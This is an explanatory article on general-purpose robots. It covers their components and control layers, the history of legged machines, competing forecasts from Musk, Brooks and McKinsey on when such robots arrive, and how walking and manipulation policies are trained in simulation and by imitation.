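# General-purpose robots: how advances in AI, batteries and materials combine, and what they mean for safety and oversight

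## What a general-purpose robot is made of

A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot that people can give many different physical tasks without fitting new hardware or writing a program for each one. The same machine might clear a table in the morning and, given a new instruction, move boxes in the afternoon. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) still describes this as a vision. Whether it becomes a product soon depends on a combination of learned control software, motors, hands, batteries and cheap manufacturing.

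Many existing machines come close to the definition without meeting it. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the standard glossary of the field, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", where autonomy means doing the intended task from its own sensing, without a person stepping in. A manipulator under remote control, or teleoperation, therefore falls outside the definition, and ISO classes it as a "robotic device". In videos of humanoids, a hidden operator can make a machine look far more capable than it is. Companies also use teleoperation to record training data.

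The industrial arm is the oldest relative of the general-purpose robot. ISO calls it "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose", but it relies mostly on engineers to adapt it. For each new job, they attach an end-effector (the tool at the tip, such as a gripper or a welding gun), add any sensors it needs and write a task program. A robot vacuum cleaner has the opposite limitation, because it can navigate an unfamiliar living room by itself but can do only one job.

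A humanoid is a robot with a torso, two arms and a roughly human layout, on legs or a wheeled base. You can tell little about what it can do from its shape alone, and humanoids that dance and box are the easiest to mistake for general-purpose robots. A 2026 article in the Hindustan Times describes what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a practised routine well but falls over when an unexpected kerb or small child interrupts it. The same article cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

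A general-purpose robot also doesn't have to look human. The article's example is Reflex, a two-metre machine in Brooklyn that answers the door to couriers and has pincers instead of hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "full humanoid" for machines with two walking legs and dexterous hands, but counts wheeled and even stationary versions as variants. *YOR* (2026) presents a cheap research robot with two arms on a wheeled base and a vertical lift, and calls the best form for this kind of work an open question.

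### Picking up a cup

*Offload or Overload* (2026) divides a robot's job into perception, planning, navigation and manipulation. A robot told to pick up a cup from a table across the room needs all four.

A robot first needs sensors to measure its own body and its surroundings. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit measures how the body is turning and accelerating. To sense its surroundings, the robot mainly uses cameras, often with a depth reading for each pixel, and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the robot has to move to reach an object, it must also work out where it is while mapping the room.

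Next, software has to turn the sentence into movement. The learned function that does this is usually called a policy. It takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent policy from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, which means it is built on a pretrained image-and-language model and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A higher-level policy first breaks a broad request such as "clean the kitchen" into short subtasks. For each subtask, the main model takes in up to four camera views, the joint positions and the text, and returns a chunk of 50 future movement commands.

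Most of the robots in that work follow 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before the model starts to compute a new chunk from newer images. If someone nudges the cup, the arm may keep reaching for the old spot for up to half a second, plus the model's computing time. Training allows for computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

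Each command sets a target position for a joint. A simple controller at the joint drives the motor harder the further the joint is from that target, and damps the motion so that it does not overshoot. The motor supplies torque, or turning force, which is measured in newton-metres and equals the force multiplied by its distance from the axis of rotation. Holding a one-kilogram object 60 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 6 newton-metres at that joint, not counting the weight of the arm.

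Once the fingers touch the cup, controlling their position is no longer enough. A gripper under position control squeezes because its target lies slightly inside the cup's wall. The fingers can't reach the target, so the controller keeps pushing, with a force that grows with the remaining gap. This force may crush a paper cup, though a ceramic mug will withstand it. Ai and colleagues list images and joint positions as their model's observations, with no separate touch signal. Other designers add one, including Figure, an American company that builds humanoids. Its Figure 03 robot has fingertip sensors that the company says can detect three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. It also has a camera in each palm for when the hand blocks the view from the head.

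Lifting the cup also shifts the robot's centre of mass. On a wide wheeled base that hardly matters. A two-legged robot relies on dynamic stability, balance that holds only while it keeps making powered corrections, so its legs have to respond to what its arms are doing. They have to respond quickly, too, and a large model is slow. Designers therefore stack controllers that run at different speeds. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, give typical rates in hertz (cycles per second):

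| Layer | Typical rate | Time per cycle | Its part in fetching the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding, planning, navigation | under 30 Hz | over 33 milliseconds | finding the cup, choosing the next step |
| Locomotion | about 50 to 200 Hz | 5 to 20 milliseconds | stepping, staying upright with an arm out |
| Actuator control | about 200 to 1,000 Hz | 1 to 5 milliseconds | driving each joint to its target |

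The slow layers can be large. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whereas Frey and colleagues say learned walking controllers have fewer than 10 million. During a 240-millisecond delay in the large model, a 1,000 Hz controller completes 240 cycles.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the same pattern in a humanoid. One layer interprets the scene and the instruction, another sets joint targets for the whole body at 200 Hz, and a small network of 10 million parameters handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Figure's own video shows the system unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, and the company says nobody intervened. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* calls this a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations, if it happened as claimed.

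### The parts and how they constrain each other

The cup example introduced most of a robot's parts: sensors, a computer, the policy that runs on it, actuators, hands, a frame and a battery. An actuator moves a joint and is usually an electric motor with gears, sensors and electronics in one housing. The frame determines how many joints there are and where they sit. Engineers count them in degrees of freedom, the independent ways a mechanism can move. An elbow hinge has one, and a robot arm commonly has six, the minimum for putting a gripper at any position and angle within reach. Liu and colleagues want at least two in the neck, so that the robot can look at the cup without turning its whole torso.

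Changing any of these parts affects the others. A bigger battery allows longer shifts, but the robot uses energy to carry the extra weight. Frey and colleagues note that the ground pushes back on a running four-legged robot with up to three times its body weight, so every extra kilogram also calls for stronger leg actuators, which are usually heavier themselves. Charging speed limits how much energy a robot can take on during a break. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Figure 03 charges at 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet, so half an hour on the charging stand would supply at most 1,000 watt-hours.

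An arm strong enough to lift a heavy crate can also injure a person standing beside it, which the Hindustan Times article lists among the trade-offs specific to robots. Padding helps a little, and Figure covers its robot in foam and soft textiles, mostly to prevent pinching. Making the robot lighter would help more, but designers have to trade that off against battery life and payload.

A dexterous hand costs more than a two-jaw gripper, and for many jobs the gripper is enough. All the robots that Ai and colleagues tested used two-jaw grippers, including those that folded laundry and made espresso. Weight also matters more at the hand than almost anywhere else, because the elbow and shoulder have to hold it up at the end of a long lever. A heavier hand reduces how much the arm can lift.

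The computer and the motors share a battery. A larger model does more arithmetic for each decision, so it uses more power, takes longer, or both. The solution is to run the model on a remote machine, and *Offload or Overload* examines how large fleets might share remote computing. The radio link then becomes part of the control system, and Frey and colleagues point out that links can be jammed or can lack bandwidth underground. A walking robot must still control its balance on board, because it cannot wait for a reply from a data centre before placing its foot.

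A policy is also tied to the robot's body through its training data, which is recorded with particular cameras in particular places, on arms of a particular length. Liu and colleagues warn that many manipulation programs fail when the viewpoint differs from those in the training data. A better camera mount can therefore make a robot perform worse until someone retrains it. Some groups respond by designing the body and the software together. *Pixel* (2026), for instance, describes a low-cost wheeled humanoid whose body, data-collection tools and learning software were planned as one system. Others try to train policies that work on different bodies. Ai and colleagues tested theirs on a pair of industrial arms much longer and heavier than the ones used to collect most of its data. Because of the different geometry, the arms had to do the same task in a different way.

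### From hopping machines to humanoids

Early walking machines stayed upright by keeping their centre of mass over their feet. In the early 1980s, Marc Raibert instead built robots that would topple if they stopped moving. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, a report to the US defence research agency DARPA on work in 1981 and 1982, describes a one-legged machine, confined to a vertical plane, that ran at up to 2.7 miles an hour and leapt over small obstacles. *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* describes one that balanced on an open floor without support, using separate controllers for forward speed, body tilt and hopping height. Honda began humanoid research in 1986 and announced the P2 in 1996. IEEE Milestones' *Honda's P2, First Bipedal Robot, 1996* credits it as the first self-contained humanoid with stable dynamic walking. It could also climb stairs and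 cross uneven floors, but it was hardly practical. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, gives its weight as 210 kilograms, its battery life as 15 minutes and its price as several million dollars. Its successor, ASIMO, followed in 2000 and became the best-known humanoid of its day.

Hydraulics, which move joints with pressurised oil, powered many of the most athletic machines of the following years, including Boston Dynamics' four-legged BigDog and its early Atlas humanoids. Atlas grew out of a project to test chemical-resistant military clothing and later competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest in which robots had to cross rubble, use tools and drive a vehicle. According to Frey and colleagues, the contest exposed the limits of humanoids at the time and helped shift the field towards four-legged robots in the late 2010s. Hydraulics also became less common. They offer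 a lot of power for their weight, but they are complicated, inefficient, noisy, expensive to maintain and prone to leaks. Custom electric motors with low gear ratios replaced them because they provide high torque and let joints yield on impact. Frey and colleagues date the current humanoid boom to 2022, and the Hindustan Times article traces the interest to Tesla's Optimus project. Nvidia, Amazon and private investors have since announced funding, and the Chinese government has set goals for mass production. Much of the money is for robots in factories and warehouses, where, as Frey and colleagues remark, many jobs take place on flat floors and do not require advanced mobility.

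## Three views of how such robots will arrive

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told journalists that humanoids were a "few-years-away problem". Six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes both men to show how widely people in the field disagree.

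Both have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells the computers that train and run robot policies, and Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. The three views also differ on what determines how quickly general-purpose robots will arrive. In the learning-first view, it depends on data and the models trained on it, while in the body-first view it depends on hands, touch, energy and durability. People who hold the narrow-use-first view look at what customers will pay for, and expect robots to spread through limited jobs and slowly become general. Many people, including Brooks, hold parts of more than one view.

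### Learning-first

People who hold the learning-first view expect robotics to progress as other fields have. Over the past two decades, speech recognition, image labelling and then language processing improved dramatically once engineers trained large networks on large collections of examples. In 2019 Rich Sutton, who later shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that building human knowledge into a system tends to get in the way of methods that exploit more computing power. Learning-first people think a network can learn movement from data, that existing bodies are good enough for a lot of useful work, and that every robot in service will record more data. If they are right, general-purpose robots are a few years away, and exactly how many years depends mainly on data and computing power.

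*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in November 2025, makes this case most directly. Generalist reports that its model's error in predicting the next movement follows a power law, so each doubling of the training data shrinks the error by the same proportion. A company that trusts such a curve can estimate how many recordings it needs, and progress then depends largely on its budget. Generalist says that robotics is "no longer limited by data". It had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation at the time and was adding over 10,000 a week, enough to double the collection in about six months.

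Figure and Tesla favour the human shape partly because they hope to train robots on video of people. Figure wants to use first-person video of everyday tasks. It argues that skills should carry over from the video because a humanoid has a human viewpoint and similar joints. Tesla has had workers film themselves folding T-shirts and picking things up, with five cameras on a helmet and backpack. Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes, also argues on economic grounds that the world could have "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks" instead of millions of specialised machines.

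Physical Intelligence is less committed to a humanoid design. Its π0.7 policy works with two-jaw grippers and no separate touch signal, and the more it can do with them, the stronger the case that today's robot bodies are already good enough.

More data would then come from the robots themselves. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids to practise tasks on their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*. He compares this to a toddler learning by playing. A Californian robotics boss cited in the Hindustan Times article estimates that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates content. The robots would not have to be competent at first, because a remote operator could take over at difficult moments and the robot could learn from the recording.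 A larger fleet would collect more data, which would improve the robots' control policies and increase sales.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble others of its kind in less than two years, or by late 2028. He points out that AI systems can already plan long sequences of steps. Once a robot can reliably perform individual acts of dexterity, he argues, AI will be able to combine them into complex jobs such as assembling a robot. His argument depends heavily on that reliability, because good planning won't get a robot through a long job if it keeps failing at single steps.

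Musk has given the most detailed dates. In November 2026 he said that no humanoid could take a dirty plate, wipe it, wash it, dry it and put it away safely, and that Optimus would be able to in 12 to 18 months, that is, between November 2027 and May 2028. Mancini points out in *Elon Musk Says ‘Pretty Much Everyone’s Going to Want One’* that this is a forecast about ability, and Tesla has announced neither a price nor a shipping date for a home version. Tesla began production in Fremont, California, in October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, roughly when Musk also expects the first deliveries to outside companies.

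Musk's record is a good reason to discount these dates. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* recalls that in January 2025 he promised 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he spoke of several hundred. Brooks cites a bolder forecast from the head of a humanoid robot company, who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. The country has roughly 130 million households, so this would take about 13 million robots, and a factory making 20,000 a week would need more than twelve years to build them. You can reject that forecast and still think that how soon the robots arrive depends mainly on learning.

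### Body-first

Brooks has been building humanoids since 1992, and his companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of Baxter and Sawyer factory robots. He agrees that machine learning transformed how computers process speech, images and language. He also concedes that language models succeeded without the experience of the physical world that everyone had expected them to need. That precedent is awkward for him because if a model can learn to write about the world without touching it, perhaps a robot can learn to handle objects by watching videos, as one reader suggested in the comments under his essay.

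Brooks replies that those earlier systems relied heavily on how people had prepared their data. Before a speech recogniser learns anything, software cuts the sound into short frames and splits it into frequency bands, using techniques that came partly from telephone engineering. Image networks receive pixels in a grid, and language models receive text as tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. In each case people had already worked out how to record a signal and send it to someone far away who could make sense of it, but nobody has done this for touch.

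The body-first argument, which builds on that gap, is that better models alone will not be enough. Human skill relies on touch and force, and video captures neither. Useful hands also have to survive hard work, and Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. A company can copy a better model to all its robots overnight, but it has to design, test and manufacture better skin, joints and batteries.

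In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) is confident, at least for the next ten years, that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. But he concedes that his argument against learning itself may be wrong. A company that found a way to record touch on a large scale would therefore answer much of his objection while keeping the learning-first method.

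In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks also estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. His example is the self-driving car. He saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. People who watch only the exciting phase, when improvements come every six months, expect everything else to move at that speed.

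A reader asked whether these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake" and said there was no reason to believe it. His answer is weak, because whether adoption is speeding up is an empirical question that a handful of past examples can't settle. But people who expect robots to spread faster than cars or phones should explain how factories, suppliers and repair services will keep up.

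James Pikul and Yichao Shi, engineers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argue for the body-first view on the basis of energy storage. In *Achieving animal endurance in robots through advanced energy storage*, Shi and Pikul (2025) find that robots modelled on animals move about as efficiently as the animals do but store less than a tenth as much energy per unit of weight. Designers have little room to add batteries, which already make up 16% of the weight of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, according to Stuff (2025).

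In *The race for animal-like endurance in mobile robots*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Pikul estimates that lithium-sulfur batteries, metal-air batteries and hydrogen fuel cells are a decade or more from practical use. But he thinks they could arrive sooner, in five to ten years, in machines where the extra energy justifies the cost, such as construction equipment or short-range aircraft. Humanoids might have to wait longer. Animal-like endurance is a demanding standard, though, and not every robot has to meet it. A rescue robot in a collapsed building may need to, but a warehouse robot always has a charger nearby.

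Brooks has put dates on his predictions since 2018, mostly in the form "no earlier than". He reviewed them in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expects dexterous hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. In his view, a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, will be an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now suspects that even those dates are too early, since he has seen no laboratory demonstration. He also predicts that no robot before 2028 will physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door.

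Brooks's newest prediction is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that dexterity may still improve markedly, because it is now far below even that level. The prediction is hard to test because a robot hand could become very useful and still look pathetic beside a human one. His predictions with specific dates are easier to score, but they fail only if something arrives early, whereas Musk's fail if it arrives late. A few years of slow progress would therefore hurt Musk's record and leave Brooks's intact, even if Brooks were wrong about why progress was slow.

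### Narrow-use-first

The narrow-use-first argument starts from what customers want, which is a job done safely, on schedule and for less than it costs now. A robot can meet those conditions much more easily for one well-defined task than for a hundred varied ones, and a wheeled base with a gripper is often enough. Where the software falls short, a person can help remotely. On this view, simple machines with human help should sell first, and robots will become more general as their makers add one job after another.

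According to the Hindustan Times article, it is much easier to build a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and a dusty factory or greasy kitchen makes this harder still. Hardware companies therefore spend much of their effort on mundane things such as wiring. Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent once a second, around the clock, would reach that number in less than eight months.

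McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* gives the fullest account of what customers are waiting for. The consultancy describes four "bridges" that companies must build to get from pilot projects to large-scale use:

| Bridge | Where humanoids stand | What McKinsey says they need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety without fences | Existing standards cover robot arms; ISO is still developing one for humanoids | Several layers of protection, with a clear route to certification |
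| Sustained uptime | 2 to 4 hours on a charge | A full shift of 8 to 12 hours, with battery swaps or fast charging |
| Dexterity and mobility | Simple grasps, reliable only in controlled conditions | Better actuators, touch sensing and training data |
| Cost | $150,000 to $500,000 for a typical prototype | $20,000 to $50,000 |

McKinsey also puts the bridges in order. Safety comes first, because a robot without approval can't leave its controlled zone. Uptime comes second, because it largely determines whether the purchase pays off. Even a very skilled robot earns little if it has to stay behind a fence and its battery runs out after three hours. Limited dexterity narrows the range of jobs, but McKinsey doesn't think it rules out the early ones. Lower costs then allow a broad rollout. This order is the main difference from the other two views, which both treat skilled handling as the main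 problem.

The four bridges also depend partly on one another. McKinsey mentions humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree that cost under $10,000, well below McKinsey's target. They have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing, so they suit research and demonstrations better than factory work. Meeting the cost target therefore matters only if the robot can also do the job.

McKinsey explains where humanoids work today by how complicated the task is and how predictable the surroundings are. The first pilots involved moderately complex, repetitive tasks in mapped factory aisles, in controlled warehouse lanes and on routine inspection routes. About 50 companies worldwide had announced plans for humanoids, but fewer than ten had reached scaled pilots or early commercial use. McKinsey calls full-scale deployment "years away" without giving a date, so its forecast is less likely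 to be proved wrong than Musk's, but also less useful.

The Hindustan Times article predicts that robots will do mainly low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, rather than starting in warehouses. A household robot might run for an hour a day, so it could get by with a small battery and parts that would wear out quickly in a factory. But homes are cluttered and full of people, so they rate poorly on McKinsey's measure of predictability. Whether homes or warehouses come first depends on whether worn parts or unpredictable surroundings turn out to be the bigger problem.

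Some companies that build humanoids sound cautious too. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, says his company has been working out how to make a humanoid that "does useful work". Agility's Digit carries plastic totes in warehouses. In the same report, Kaan Dogrusoz, the chief executive of Weave Robotics, compares today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He thinks the idea is right but the technology isn't ready. Hand-held computers later became common, so the comparison also suggests that humanoids could eventually succeed.

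A company selling a narrow service may keep remote operators as a permanent part of the product, rather than using them as temporary teachers, as in Musk's and Gajewski's learning-first view. The Hindustan Times article describes delivery firms whose workers in low-wage countries each oversee a few semi-autonomous vehicles, and suggests that remote operation may be enough to make some robots profitable. Waymo also has remote staff who can give a taxi instructions when its software can't handle a situation. If general-purpose robots follow this path, they could appear in many places well before they can work alone.

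Brooks also takes this view of the longer term. He expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but with wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups for hands. He expects them to take different forms for different specialised jobs, though people will still call them all humanoids. If he is right, the number of humanoids will be a poor measure of how general robots have become.

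### Where the views agree

All three groups think robots have benefited from cheap parts developed for other products. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, calls this a "golden age" for putting robots to work. Smartphones made cameras and motion sensors cheaper, and electric scooters did the same for strong motors and batteries. A three-dollar processor in a household appliance now outperforms the main computer of a robot from 15 years ago. Learning-first companies use the same parts. The groups also partly agree on price, since Musk's eventual target for Optimus, $20,000 to $30,000, lies within McKinsey's range.

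They also agree that the hand is hard to develop. Tesla's management calls it the hardest part of Optimus to develop, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a French account of the company's statements. Brooks and McKinsey both list hands among the main obstacles. They disagree about whether solving the problem will take Tesla another year or the whole field another decade.

Nobody puts much trust in demonstrations, either. Brooks calls them "humanoid theater". In November 2026, Musk said that humanoid demonstrations so far had been staged or pre-programmed, and promised an "authentic" one from Tesla. That same month, a person remotely controlled an Optimus as it handed out snacks at a conference in Austin.

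Musk's plans for the first customers are also close to McKinsey's. He expects Optimus to start with industrial and repetitive work, and thinks the first big money will come from heavy industry, such as mining and refining ore. He also accepts that production is a separate problem. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that he warned shareholders in December 2026 that making Optimus at scale is substantially harder than building prototypes. At the same meeting, he forecast that a useful robot would be made at scale around the last quarter of 2027.

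### Where they part, and what each predicts for 2027 to 2030

Because of this overlap, a factory full of Optimus robots moving parts in 2028 would fit all three views reasonably well. The table lists predictions on which the views differ more clearly. Entries with a name are forecasts somebody has made. Those in italics follow from the view's premises, but nobody has put a date on them.

| Disputed point | Learning-first | Body-first | Narrow-use-first |
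|---|---|---|---|
| Does more data produce general skill? | Optimus can wash and put away dishes by May 2028 (Musk) | *Robots that learn from video keep failing at jobs that depend on touch* | *Robots do a few repeatable tasks well, and each new one takes extra work* |
| Are hands and touch good enough? | *Current hands, or modest improvements on them, are enough* | Dexterous hands not generally available before 2030 (Brooks) | *Grippers and suction cups do most of the paid work* |
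| Does energy hold robots back? | *Charging breaks are a minor cost* | New battery types five to ten years away at best, and perhaps longer for humanoids (Pikul) | *Battery swaps and fast charging cover a shift at prepared sites* |
| How fast can production grow? | 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 (Musk) | *Robots spread slowly, more like self-driving cars than software* | *Output grows with proven jobs, and simpler designs bring prices down* |
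| Can robots do paid work reliably? | Robots can assemble robots by late 2028 (Gajewski) | No profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity before late 2035 (Brooks) | *Carrying and inspection pay off first, often with remote help* |
| Can strong robots work near people? | Humanoids in 10% of US homes by 2030 (an unnamed chief executive) | Walking humanoids stay unsafe at close range until their mechanics change (Brooks) | *Robots leave their fences site by site as standards allow* |

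The views in the first two rows both depend largely on whether a robot can learn skilled handling without a rich sense of touch. Reaching into a bag to find one object among several would be a good test, because the camera can't see inside. If policies that learned from video can do this with today's robot hands, the body-first view loses its main premise. If they can do it only after companies add touch sensors and record their readings, Brooks will have been right that robots need touch data, though possibly wrong about when capable robots will arrive.

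Learning-first companies also disagree about data. William Shi, who runs the European operations of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, says in the Hindustan Times article that all robotics companies face "a big lack of data". That is hard to reconcile with Generalist's claim that data no longer limits the field. Musk's plan to have thousands of robots practise also makes little sense unless Tesla needs much more data than it has. If Shi is right, the first large fleets will have to start work before their policies are very good, which would make the learning-first path more like the narrow-use one.

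The body-first and narrow-use-first views both expect grippers to be common in 2030, but they differ over whether a robot can earn money without good hands. McKinsey thinks it can, by doing simple transport and inspection. Brooks's ten-year forecast is about humanoids with at least minimal dexterity, so a humanoid that made a profit by sorting mixed small parts in 2029 would clearly contradict it, but a profitable tote carrier might not.

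To distinguish learning-first from narrow-use-first, it would help to know how many different jobs one robot does for the same customer and how much engineering each new job takes. Sales figures don't measure this, because a company could sell a million robots that each do one thing. Gajewski's forecast offers a test, because assembling a robot involves many different small operations. A machine that learned them all from general training would support his view, while a production line of robots that each tighten one kind of screw would resemble existing factory automation.

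Safety could delay all of these tests. A commenter under Brooks's essay, writing as one of Digit's makers, described a 24-month roadmap to a robot that could safely leave its fenced work cell in an industrial setting, and called the timeline conservative. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not. The comment was posted after September 2025, so it should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether the timeline was realistic.

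## How robots learn to walk and handle objects

Most legged robots learn to walk by trial and error in simulation, while most robots that handle objects learn by imitating recordings of people operating real robots by remote control. The methods differ because simulators can reproduce a robot's body and firm ground quite accurately, but reproduce a towel or a drawer full of cutlery much less accurately. Walking is also a single skill that engineers can score with one formula, whereas handling covers thousands of jobs, each with its own objects and definition of success.

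This helps to explain why robots seem to struggle with tasks that people find easy, even when they do well at harder ones. Hans Moravec noted in the late 1980s that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at things young children can do. The investor Stephanie Zhan paraphrased him at a conference covered by Fortune (2025), saying, "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard." Physical Intelligence gives the example of chess, where choosing a move is easy for a machine but picking up the piece is hard.

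### Learning to walk in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a robot acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A simulated walking robot starts with the readings a real one would have, such as its joint angles, how its body is turning and how fast it should walk. The policy returns a target position for each joint. A simulated motor controller converts the targets into torques, and the physics program calculates how the feet push on the ground and where the body goes next. The program then issues a reward and the cycle repeats. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

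J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over many attempts. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers usually reward the policy for matching a commanded speed and penalize it for problems such as falling or jerky leg movements. Choosing these rewards and penalties takes a lot of work, because a reward for speed alone can produce an ugly shuffle that would soon wear out a real robot. Frey and colleagues add that strict speed tracking can prevent a policy from learning to jump over a gap. Rewarding the robot for reaching a position instead lets it slow down, crouch or leap on the way.

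The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It makes an action more likely if the results were better than expected in that situation, and less likely if they were worse. It also limits how far the policy can shift in one update, since a big change could ruin a gait that almost works. PPO soon discards old attempts because they came from an outdated policy, so it needs an enormous number of new ones.

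Graphics processors make this practical. One chip can simulate thousands of robots at once, and simulated robots don't break when they fall. In an hour, 4,000 copies running at real-time speed gather 4,000 hours of experience, or more than five months of non-stop walking. Some teams first train a "teacher" policy with information no real robot has, such as the exact friction under each foot, then train a "student" to copy it using realistic sensor readings. Even with all this experience, the walking networks that Frey and colleagues describe need fewer than 10 million parameters.

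### From the simulator to the ground

A policy usually performs worse on a physical robot than in the simulator where it learned. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond late, and real floors have slippery patches. The policy may also have come to rely on a quirk of the simulated physics.

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate through system identification, in which they record how the real motors respond to commands and adjust the simulated motors to match. They can also make the policy less dependent on an accurate simulator through domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics, such as a heavier body, weaker motors or a slippery floor. A policy that keeps the robot walking under all these conditions will probably work on the real robot, as long as real conditions fall within the simulated range.

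The drawback of randomised training, according to Frey and colleagues, is that it produces a compromise gait that isn't tailored to any particular robot or surface, much as a person who expects ice everywhere walks cautiously on dry pavement. Some newer policies estimate properties such as friction as the robot walks and adapt to them.

Another approach is to learn the simulator's errors. The Decoder describes ASAP, a method from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University that trains a robot in simulation and then uses a second model to correct for differences between its virtual and physical movements. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained with ASAP jumped forward more than a metre.

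With these techniques, a walking policy can often work zero-shot, without any further training on the physical robot, but nobody can yet prove in general that such a policy is safe. Current simulators cannot yet simulate some surfaces. Frey and colleagues mention vegetation that tangles the feet and ground that deforms underfoot. Many walking policies also perceive only the shape of the terrain, which makes a heap of loose stones hard to distinguish from solid rock.

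### The "blind gymnast" problem

Backflips and dance routines come from the same kind of training. Engineers record a person's movements, adapt them to the robot's limbs and weight, and reward the policy for following them closely. The simulator only has to model the robot's body and a flat floor accurately, so progress can be very fast. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the fastest robot had taken more than 20 seconds.

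Jim Fan's comparison of such robots to a blind gymnast explains why these feats are weak evidence that a robot can cope with surprises. A gymnast might complete a well-practised routine blindfolded if nobody had moved the mat. Similarly, the robot's routine can succeed because the real floor matches the simulated one and nothing gets in the way. The Hindustan Times article mentions an obvious remedy, which is to add random trip hazards to the training. But somebody has to think of each kind of hazard, and a robot that has practised with kerbs may still trip over a dog lead.

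Some athletic robots can sense their surroundings. Frey and colleagues describe research on robot parkour, in which machines cross gaps, high obstacles and narrow spaces by combining different movements with a learned representation of the scene. Reinforcement learning can produce policies that react to what is in front of the robot if the training includes the right sensors and enough variety.

Public competitions are more informative than company videos because a company can't pick its best take in a competition. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* makes this point about the Beijing games, which also produced many spectacular failures. An even better test would be to shove the robot halfway through its routine or move an obstacle after training.

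### Why objects are harder to simulate

Handling objects requires more precision than walking, in which a robot makes contact mainly through its feet and a few millimetres rarely matter. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot has to fit an electric screwdriver to a screw three millimetres wide, to within a fraction of a millimetre. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 centimetres from the gripper, so an error of one degree at the wrist moves the tip by about 1.7 millimetres. A simulator useful for this task would have to predict how the screwdriver shifts in the gripper when its tip meets the screw. That shift depends on friction and on tiny deformations of the fingers. If the simulator gets these wrong, the policy learns to correct for slips that don't occur on the real robot.

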